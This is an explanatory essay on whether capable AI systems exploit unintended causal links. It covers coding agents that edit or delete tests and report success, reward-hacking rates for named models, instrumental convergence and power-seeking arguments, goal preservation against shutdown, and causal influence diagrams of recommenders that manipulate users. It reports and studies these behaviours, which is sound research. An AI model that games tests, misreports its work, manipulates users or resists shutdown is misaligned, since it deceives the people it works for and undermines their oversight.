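# Whether capable AI systems will exploit instrumental causal links to their goals

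## What it means to use an instrumental causal link

An instrumental causal link is a chain of cause and effect from an action a system can take, through some intermediate effect, to an outcome the system pursues. AI safety researchers ask whether more capable AI systems will find and exploit such links, including ones their designers never meant them to use. "Exploit" is used here in a neutral sense, to mean choosing an action because of its effect on the outcome through that link. Much of the interest in this question comes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that capable systems with very different goals would use the same means, such as gathering resources.

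A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Suppose a programmer tells one to fix a project that fails its test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the main code gives the right answers, so that the suite passes. The agent can repair the code, or it can edit the tests until the broken code passes. Both actions cause a pass, so they earn the same score if the score counts only the pass. The programmer had the first causal link in mind, from repairing the code to passing the tests. Editing the tests is an unintended link, which means it raises the measured outcome by a route the programmer did not want the agent to take.

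This happens in ordinary work. In one of the 8,600 real sessions studied in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted a failing test and then reported the update complete. But editing a test is not improper in itself. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or altered test files, compared with 13% of other commits, and much of that was presumably routine maintenance. Whether an edit uses an unintended link depends on what the programmer wanted, which nobody can tell from the edit alone.

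### Policies, rewards and causal graphs

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score its behaviour with a number called the reward, and adjust the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. An optimal policy scores as high as any policy can. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how this works for coding models. Developers build exercises from real software repositories and treat a passing test suite as the reward for solving the task. So training rewards the pass in the example. Scoring well on such a measure without doing the intended task is usually called reward hacking.

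A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses tools to act over many steps. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, models such an agent as three parts: a language model, context and tools. The agent's policy is then a probability distribution over its next action, given the goal, the tools and the context up to that step.

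In a causal graph, points stand for variables and arrows for what affects what. A causal influence diagram also marks which points are decisions and which are utilities, the quantities the system pursues. The coding example has two paths:

decision → code → test result → score

decision → tests → test result → score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a similar pair for a system that recommends posts so as to maximise clicks. It can choose posts that suit the user's interests, or it can choose polarising posts that shift the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable. Both paths appear in the diagram as ordinary arrows. Which of them the designers wanted is a further fact, and the graph does not contain it. (Everitt and colleagues also give a formal condition, the instrumental control incentive, for when an objective rewards control over a variable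 on such a path.)

### Means, correlations and side effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that causal relationships are "potentially exploitable for purposes of manipulation and control". If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. If the two are merely correlated, changing one doesn't change the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both, so turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

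In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) uses a letter from her insurer as an example. The company's life insurance customers live longer, on average, than customers of commercial insurers, but the company conceded that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Stopping smoking, however, can lengthen a smoker's life. Cartwright argues that the difference between strategies that work and those that don't depends on causal laws "and on nothing weaker".

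The same distinction applies to the coding agent. Suppose projects with good comments tend to pass their tests because careful programmers write both good comments and good code. An agent that had learned only this correlation would add comments, and the tests would still fail. To exploit a causal link, a system needs something that tracks what causes what. This could be an explicit model of how the parts fit together, or a habit that training has shaped to fit the causal relationship.

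Side effects are a harder case, because the action really does cause them. An action has indefinitely many effects, and few of them are the reason for it. In an example from *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024), buying a coffee makes the buyer poorer, but nobody buys coffee for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for telling intended effects from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The test is whether Bob would still light the fire if one of these outcomes were guaranteed whatever he did. He would not if the money were guaranteed, so getting the money was his aim. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

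Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, the formal version runs as follows. Let π be the policy the system follows, π′ some alternative, U the system's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The system follows π in order to cause Y if, for some π′,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′ with Y held at the values it takes under π,

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality in Y's place. Without the second clause, Alice's car would slip back in: money and car together satisfy the inequality, but the money is enough alone.

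Guaranteeing the coding agent a pass whether or not it edits the tests would show why it edits them. If it then leaves them alone, it had been editing them in order to pass. If it still edits them, it had another reason, perhaps that the tests were wrong.

Such a test doesn't require looking inside the system, but its result is reliable only if the system adapts sensibly. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about taking aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered the question about aspirin, so the purpose of the earlier reply was to get help to the user. In another exchange, an extra sentence made the model refuse a translation it had previously supplied, and someone who applied the test naively would conclude that GPT-4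 had an aim it probably did not have.

### Four conditions for exploiting a link

A system exploits a link when four things hold together:

1. The link exists, so that the action really does change the outcome.
2. The system has information about the link.
3. Using the link does better, by what the system pursues, than the alternatives open to it.
4. No competing value, instruction or trained habit outweighs that advantage.

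Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran what amounts to the test-suite example at scale in *ImpossibleBench*, and their variations show that some of the conditions can hold without the others. They took existing programming tasks, changed the tests to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to put the specification first. A solution that follows the specification can't pass, so every pass comes through an unintended link. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one expected value had been altered, but only 2.9% of short algorithmic problems with the same kind of alteration.

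Whether a link exists is a fact about the environment. The environment's builders can often find out by inspecting it, with or without a causal graph, and can sometimes remove the link. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate of such passes fell to nearly zero, but the agents also lost the information in the tests and did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and prevented agents from editing them. Agents could still exploit another link by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the answer needed to pass.

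Information matters separately because an action can serve a goal by accident. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He gets the outcome he wanted, but he did not run the man over to get it. A system can also act on a link that does not exist. When Gui placed coding models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, nearly every model still tried to recover an existing answer instead of deriving one, mostly on the hardest problems.

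Gui considers this a shortcut that the models learned in leaky training environments, "not a sign of intelligence". The attempts fit that reading, but they would equally fit an agent that plans ahead and cannot know that the answer is gone. They therefore do not show whether the models act from habit or from means-end reasoning, which is choosing an action by working out what would bring about the end. The difference matters most for links that never came up in training, where habit is less useful. Theorems about what a capable agent must know of its environment and measurements of agents that overlook means available to them both bear on the information condition.

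The third condition includes the phrase "by what the system pursues" because that can differ from what the designers rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent for CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the far right, so a link that led to coins would not have helped it achieve what it was pursuing.

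The advantage of a link also depends on the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate then fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Philosophical arguments and theorems about optimal policies also bear on whether a link offers an advantage, as do experiments with small trained agents, where the researchers at least know which reward they set.

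Whether anything outweighs the advantage is the hardest condition to settle in advance, because it depends on everything training has put into a particular system. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, and o3 went from above 85% to 33%. The strict wording added a counterweight by forbidding the agent to bend the code to fit the tests, and it improved the alternative by telling the agent to stop and report flawed tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a single-author preprint, found pass rates of 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 5.6% for Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for Haiku 5.5 on short problems with one altered value. Adding one sentence against special-casing the tests cut Sonnet's passes from 22 of 60 to 1. Evidence on this condition can come only from the behaviour of actual systems, through staged tests, records of training and real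 use, and attempts to train the behaviour away.

### "Can", "has reason to" and "will"

An agent that honestly repairs the code also meets all four conditions, through the link the programmer intended. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects on the world. A coding agent must be able to connect a line of code to a test result to fix a bug. Competence consists in using causal links, and a sceptic can grant that capable systems use plenty of them. The dispute is about unintended links and how reliably systems will use them, and it often mixes up three claims.

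To say that a system *can* use an instrumental link is to make a claim about its capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Whether the system *has reason to* use the link depends on its goal and situation, and an analyst can establish this without running the system. Whether it *will* use the link depends on its propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system tends to do. Systems with similar capability profiles can still differ considerably in propensity, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that these differences predict differences in their task performance.

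Published rates of reward hacking show a large gap between what models can do and what they will do. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates on a tracker from the AI security company Gray Swan run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra is probably able to do what Flash does, despite its much lower rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 scores 4.1% on the Gray Swan tracker, so even a single model's rate depends on the tasks.

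*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the task specification at least some of the time, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. Greater capability need not have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally produced more unintended passes, but Anthropic's newer, more capable models produced fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. An argument that a goal gives a system reason to use a link therefore predicts behaviour only with the further premise that nothing else in the system outweighs that reason.

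## The argument from means-end reasoning and its critics

The best-known argument that capable systems will use instrumental links starts from what a goal gives any system reason to do. Steve Omohundro put it forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012. Omohundro began with physics: computing and acting both take space, time, matter and free energy. He concluded, in a sentence that Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes, that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment.)

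Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies, not conscious urges. Some readers still objected to the word, and to his talk of systems that "want" and "try", as *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, recounts. Bostrom wrote of instrumental values instead. In steps, the argument they share is this:

1. The system has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake.
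2. Some means, such as more computing power, would raise the chance of reaching that goal.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this.
4. A system that recognises such a means takes it.
5. So the system takes the means.

Instrumental convergence is the further thesis that some means serve so many goals that an observer can predict them without knowing the agent's goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) lists the usual candidates: self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources, developing better technology and keeping one's goals unchanged.

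### What the argument needs

A system doesn't need a separate appetite for any of these means. Arbital compares them to plane tickets. Airline passengers have nearly all bought tickets, but they did so because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Let U be a system's utility function, and suppose the system follows whichever policy π has the highest expected U. To call a set of policies X convergent is to claim that, for most U,

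the policy π that maximises expected U belongs to X,

even though U never mentions X.

Means-end reasoning supports a means only if it is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. A traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but could also get there for $400. Broad descriptions of means, such as "acquire resources", meet this standard fairly easily, since doing without resources is seldom the better plan. A narrow one, such as "acquire resources by mining with pickaxes", probably fails, because some other method is likely to work better. Most unintended links to a goal are narrow in this sense. The argument gives a coding agent a reason to get its tests to pass by whatever route works best, but showing that editing the tests is the best route requires examining the particular project.

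The system also has to know about the link. According to an Arbital article, a system will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more resources. Training could produce the same behaviour without that understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system then does better, training may strengthen whatever behaviour led them to add it. Machine learning systems in 2016 were, according to the article, well short of both that understanding and learning the behaviour through training.

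Fourie gives a version of the argument that does not attribute wants to the system. He treats AI systems as artefacts whose makers and users impose ends on them. When a system pursues such an end over a long period in a particular environment, certain conditions become necessary for it, much as a bed has to bear weight if anyone is to sleep on it. This avoids the complaint about human-like motives, but necessity is a strong claim. Most of the means on the usual list only make success more likely, and many systems finish their tasks without acquiring anything.

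Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current defence of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that drivers have many destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. They apply this to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which they expect to care about many strange things. They see the danger as indifference rather than malice, because none of those things would be best served by people who are alive, happy and free.

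Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that, as means to its goals, such a system would want to survive, gather resources, improve itself and stop people from building a rival superintelligence that it might have to share with. It would prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week leaves less time for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would also prefer plans in which other agents make few of the decisions.

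Whether a system would keep seeking resources depends largely on its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable" to explain why an undivided universe would be worth having. Even a modest-sounding goal can be open-ended. Arbital describes a system that wants only to keep one button pressed for as long as possible, a goal with no upper limit, and argues that it would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. A system that wants a test suite to pass by Friday has far less to gain from a fortress. More resources might still slightly raise its chance of success, but it would pursue them only if it valued that tiny increase more than everything it would have to give up to get them.

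### From useful to pursued

The step from recognising a means to taking it has drawn the most criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis joins two claims that need separate support. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. (The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had already drawn a similar distinction, according to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*.) Several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

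Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may therefore recognise a useful means to some of them and not use it because it would violate others.

Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support fears of catastrophe, because it leaves open how far an agent will go in pursuing the means to its goals. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people rob banks and very few seek control of the world. He therefore defines a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that neither the leading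 informal arguments nor the theorems about power-seeking establish this claim.

Much of the dispute is about whether an AI system would have anything like Thorstad's scruples. For the argument that it might not, Thorstad cites Joe Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 developers will have the ability and strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, but will find aligned ones much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some of the misaligned ones will then seek power over people. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. In the bank example, a misaligned agent is like someone who wants the money and lacks some or all of the values that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank.

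Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but nobody need fear it. To produce a catastrophe, the system would have to consider human disempowerment far less bad than it is, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it would outweigh disempowerment. He grants that training goes wrong in smaller ways. In one case, designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, but it learned to stand the red brick on its end. But many such examples come from very simple systems, and he argues that none comes close to the degree of misalignment that the argument requires.

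He also thinks that language models understand human values too well to make mistakes on that scale. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do with tools, a measured target and a causal link that nobody had pointed out. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 often broke a clear instruction to follow the specification when that was the only way to pass. Understanding an instruction evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow it when doing so would lower its score. However, bending code to fit a faulty test is far less extreme than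 inducing tumours in everyone, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offered instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that alignment will succeed. Svarc objected that they had not shown that powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity. States, for instance, seek power without wiping out all their competitors. Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and agree that an AI system might want power but not enough to destroy anyone. They add that states deter one another partly because their strength is comparable, and that people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful system.

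They also suggest that an AI system's desire for self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly replace AI systems with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. The size of the danger then depends on the system's situation as well as its goal, and they propose estimating it in stages: the chance that a system seeks power, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe given both. For their purposes, it is enough if the result lowers the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points. This conclusion is far weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, and much easier to defend.

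### Whether capable systems must pursue goals

All of this assumes that a capable system has goals and acts to achieve them. Thorstad notes that this may not be obvious, citing Bales (2025), but doesn't press the point. People often support the assumption with coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. A trader can collect three pennies over three swaps and leave them with the drink they started with. Someone with consistent preferences avoids this kind of loss.

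In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the lesson that people draw from such cases. They conclude that whatever you care about, you do best to put consistent numerical values on it and maximise the expected total. They infer that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning they will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

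Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticised this reasoning in 2018 because an observer can describe any behaviour as coherent. A machine that only blinks maximises a utility function that gives its top score to blinking. If coherence permits every pattern of behaviour, it can't show that advanced systems will gather resources. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, grants that a maximiser of most utility functions would behave as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. But it denies that most possible minds are utility maximisers in the usual sense, even if some utility function fits each one's behaviour.

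Grace answers that an observer's ability to rationalise behaviour doesn't make the behaviour coherent. Coherence arguments concern the fit between what a creature does and what goes on inside it, including its preferences. If the blinking machine has an internal preference for making tea, blinking all day serves it badly, whatever utility function an observer might invent. She describes two ways this could affect real systems. An agent that notices it loses something because of its preferences has an incentive to reform them. And whoever designs agents, or selects them for success, has an incentive to produce ones that don't waste their efforts.

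Grace claims only that there is a force towards goal pursuit, and for current systems selection is the more important part of that force. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for completing software projects that take hundreds of steps. Policies that lose track of the objective, stop at the first error or use up their computing budget early will earn less reward, so training will make them rarer. The remaining policies will tend to steer towards a finished project from many different starting points. That tendency is enough to make them favour useful means, whether or not anyone calls it having a goal.

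Systems selected for finishing projects pursue goals within a task, but that selection doesn't obviously give them open-ended preferences about the universe. A trained habit may be enough to make them use means that come up repeatedly. Developers also have some choice about what they build. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that superintelligence might arrive as a collection of narrow, task-specific systems instead of one general agent. It also discusses pressures that could lead developers to build agents anyway. The popularity of coding agents suggests that those pressures are real, but it doesn't show how far such agents' goals will extend beyond their assigned tasks.

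### Giving up a goal

Keeping one's goals unchanged is on the usual list of instrumental goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard reasoning. A system that cares only about maximising a certain utility function will not choose an action it predicts would change that function, because afterwards it would no longer be maximising what it now cares about. Gallow's decision-theoretic work, *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires.

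Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that people display such rationality insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They claim that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

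Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She did not fail at her goal on Monday, because nobody had offered her any cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. So she never failed to do what the goal required while she had it.

The obvious reply is that the mistake happened on Monday. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper develops this reply with another of the paper's examples, slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up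 something she needs to get one.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to ensure that she later lacks the means to her goal, for instance by throwing away the paint. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after she has stopped having the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, and that an agent can be irrational in this way before any failure occurs. This seems right for ordinary goals. Someone who wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday wants it to be blue then even if they will have stopped wanting this by Wednesday.

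A more general difficulty comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view, discussed by Andreou (2023), that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment in it. Tenenbaum was not writing about AI systems that change their goals, but if he is right, finding no irrational moment in Marian's two days would not show that she was rational.

Another commenter in the same discussion states the disagreement in terms of what the agent maximises. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the values the agent has now, and V_t the values it will have at time t. An agent might choose its actions to maximise either of these:

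expected sum over t of V_0(s_t)

expected sum over t of V_t(s_t)

An agent that maximises the upper sum judges the whole future by its present values, so it will normally resist changes to them. An agent that maximises the lower sum would do best to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. Ronya maximises neither sum. She counts a missed cake as a failure only if she still wants cake when she misses it, and she sees no gain in changing her mind, so her goal gives her no reason to keep it or drop it.

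Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it and is usually rational. He denies only that rationality requires it, and says that the paper does not predict what any agent will do. The commenter who wrote out the two sums thinks developers are likely to build systems that judge the future by the values they have now, partly because people are roughly like that and partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on assumptions about how developers will build AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence.

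The paper's argument therefore doesn't affect most of the list. A system that continues to want to make paperclips fails by its own standard if it passes up the metal it needs. The same applies to better technology and to most self-improvement. Survival is less clear, because after a shutdown the system presumably has no goals left to fail at. The reasoning that excuses Marian thus seems to excuse a system that lets someone switch it off. Anyone who thinks that a system with unfinished work has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown should probably doubt the exception that Southan and colleagues make for goals.

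### Whether the thesis predicts anything

Another objection is that instrumental convergence is too vague to predict anything. Bostrom's version refers to a "wide range" of goals and "many" intelligent agents. If a system gathers resources, a defender can count that as confirmation, and if it does not, the defender can say its goal was one of the exceptions.

Arbital proposes a more exact version of the claim. It counts a class of policies X as convergent if, among all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, at least 90% seem to have their best findable policy in X. The article admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and the test relies on intuition because nobody can carry out the count. The test can still rule out a proposed strategy. Trading with people and respecting their property would help a paperclip maker more than doing nothing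 would, but Arbital rejects this as a convergent strategy on the grounds that an unopposed superintelligence could make more paperclips by ignoring property rights.

The thesis is also not true by definition. One answer in *Exercise*, a discussion thread on whether a world without instrumental convergence is conceivable, describes toy worlds in which the steps towards any two goals have nothing in common. In such a world, an observer could identify a system's goal from the steps it took, but nobody could predict those steps without already knowing the goal. In the actual world, the steps towards different goals overlap because energy, money and computing power are useful for so many purposes.

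The thesis can have content without forecasting what a particular system will do, and its defenders differ on whether it supports such forecasts. Arbital describes convergence as a fact about the space of possible agents. It explicitly does not present convergence as a prediction about any research lab, since developers might deliberately build an agent that avoids the strategy in question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that convergence allows "relatively easy calls about what ASIs will do in practice" (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). Their claim relies on the further premise that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape.

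The prediction depends mostly on that premise. If training picks goals almost at random from a huge range, what most goals favour is a good guide to what a new system will favour. But if training reliably produces systems with something like Thorstad's scruples, we can infer very little about them from a count over short computer programs. Arbital makes a similar point with the example of an oak tree. Someone who treasures the tree will not cut it down for wood, however many other possible goals that would serve. When a system's objective is known, an analyst can check directly which links that objective rewards, without counting goals.

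## When an objective rewards using a link: causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to make this check before anyone trains or runs the system. Their diagram for the recommender that maximises clicks has five nodes:

- *Original opinions* are the user's opinions before the recommender shows anything.
- The *model of original opinions* is the recommender's estimate of them.
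- *Posts* is the decision node.
- *Influenced opinions* are the user's opinions after seeing the posts.
- *Clicks* is the utility node.

The arrows run like this:

original opinions → model of original opinions → posts

original opinions → influenced opinions

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

The arrow into the decision, unlike the others, shows what the recommender can observe when it chooses. The diagram contains no numbers. To calculate anything, the analyst has to give every node except the decision a function that sets its value from the nodes that point to it and some random factors. One diagram therefore fits many different models of the user.

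The recommender would get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions, because some opinions lead to more clicks than others. But no arrow leads from posts to original opinions, so the recommender can't change them. It can affect the user's influenced opinions, which also affect clicks. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if controlling the variable would help it meet its objective and its decision can affect the variable.

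### The incentive to change opinions

Let π* be an optimal policy, U the utility and d some other decision the system could have made. Write X_d for the value that a variable X would have had under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

expected U under π* with X set to X_d ≠ expected U under π*

given what the system has observed. The decision keeps all its other effects, and only its influence through X changes.

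Some invented numbers show how this works. A calm user clicks on a political post with probability 0.2 and an agitated user with probability 0.6, and the post agitates half of users. An apolitical post gets a click with probability 0.3 and agitates nobody. All users start out calm. The expected clicks are:

political post: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

apolitical post: 0.30

A recommender rewarded for real clicks will show the political post. To test whether it has an incentive to influence users' opinions, we calculate the expected clicks on that post if users held the opinions they would have had after seeing the apolitical one. These users are all calm, so expected clicks fall from 0.40 to 0.20. This difference shows that the incentive exists. Without agitating users, the political post would get fewer expected clicks than the apolitical one.

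Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks each post is predicted to get, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the example, the political post now scores 0.20 and the apolitical post 0.30, so the recommender shows the apolitical one. It still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to choose posts the user would like. But the model has to predict what the original user would click. If it learns from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. A forum post, *Counterfactual control incentives*, argues that objectives of this type have problems when the original and the influenced variable depend on each other.

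The redesign removes the incentive to change opinions, but not the effect. The discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives* points out that the arrow from posts to influenced opinions is still there. If calm users clicked on the political post with probability 0.35, the redesigned recommender would show it and agitate half of them as a side effect. (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the idea of leaving chosen paths out of an objective.)

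### A theorem about paths

Everitt and colleagues prove that an analyst can find possible incentives from the diagram alone. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

"Admits" means that at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive.

There can be no incentive without such a path, because the two expected utilities are then equal under any policy. If the decision does not lead to X, X_d is the same as X, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), gives the example of a lecturer who can change attendance by putting a lecture online, but cannot change whether students are sick. If the decision does lead to X, but X does not lead to the utility, the swap may change X, but U stays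 the same.

To prove the other direction, we only need to build one model with the incentive. On any path from the decision through X to a utility node, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each later variable copy the one before it. Everything else is set to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Under that choice, setting X to the value it would have had if the decision were 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

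In the diagram for the coding agent, the code and the tests each lie on a path from the decision to the score, so the theorem implies that the agent can have an incentive to control either one. Making the tests read-only removes the arrow from the decision to the tests, which also removes any incentive to control them.

### What a path leaves open

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the probabilities. Suppose agitated users click on the political post with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, and click on the apolitical post as often as calm users do. The political post now gets 0.25 clicks on average, so the recommender prefers the apolitical one. Agitating users would not change how often they click on the apolitical post, so the recommender has no incentive to control their opinions, even though the diagram is unchanged.

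An incentive also doesn't have to be harmful. If agitated users clicked on the apolitical post with a probability of only 0.1, agitating half of them would lower its expected clicks from 0.30 to 0.20. The recommender would then have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it would get more clicks by keeping users calm. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is compared with others.

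The definition also concerns optimal policies. A recommender that hasn't learned that agitation affects clicks has the same diagram and the same incentive as one that has, but it will not act on that incentive. The analysis covers two of the four conditions for exploiting a link, namely whether the link exists and whether using it improves performance on the objective. It leaves out whether the system has learned about the link and whether anything else in the system outweighs the advantage.

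The restriction to one decision still allows sequences of actions, because choosing a policy for a whole sequence counts as one decision. The need to know the graph is a bigger problem. Suppose every political post agitates every user. Records of posts, opinions and clicks would then be equally consistent with opinions causing clicks and with posts causing clicks directly while opinions have no effect. The recommender has an incentive to control opinions only if opinions cause clicks, and more data from its own choices can't settle whether they do.

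Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the relevant causal relationships because they built the system and its objective. That is reasonable for a recommender with a fixed menu of posts. But causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in their diagrams, and a language-model agent that writes its own tools can create links that the diagram leaves out.

The utility node can also cause problems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If designers reward a means, an agent that maximises the reward has a reason to pursue that means even where it no longer helps anyone. The diagram would correctly include an arrow from the means to the utility node, without showing that the arrow is based on a mistaken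 belief.

### Testing a system's reasons

An instrumental control incentive comes from an objective and an environment. Ward and colleagues ask instead why a particular system follows the policy it does. In one of their examples, a recommender earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. The user watches anything that matches this preference, and also anything addictive. Serving the preference and serving addictive content both earn 1 every time, so both policies are optimal under this objective. Only the system's behaviour can show which one it has learned.

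To test whether a system intends an outcome, they ask whether it would still act as it does if the outcome were guaranteed. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the system intends to cause the outcome. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender gets credit for the viewing. It would get that credit whatever it showed, so it does not intend the user to "watch" in those circumstances.

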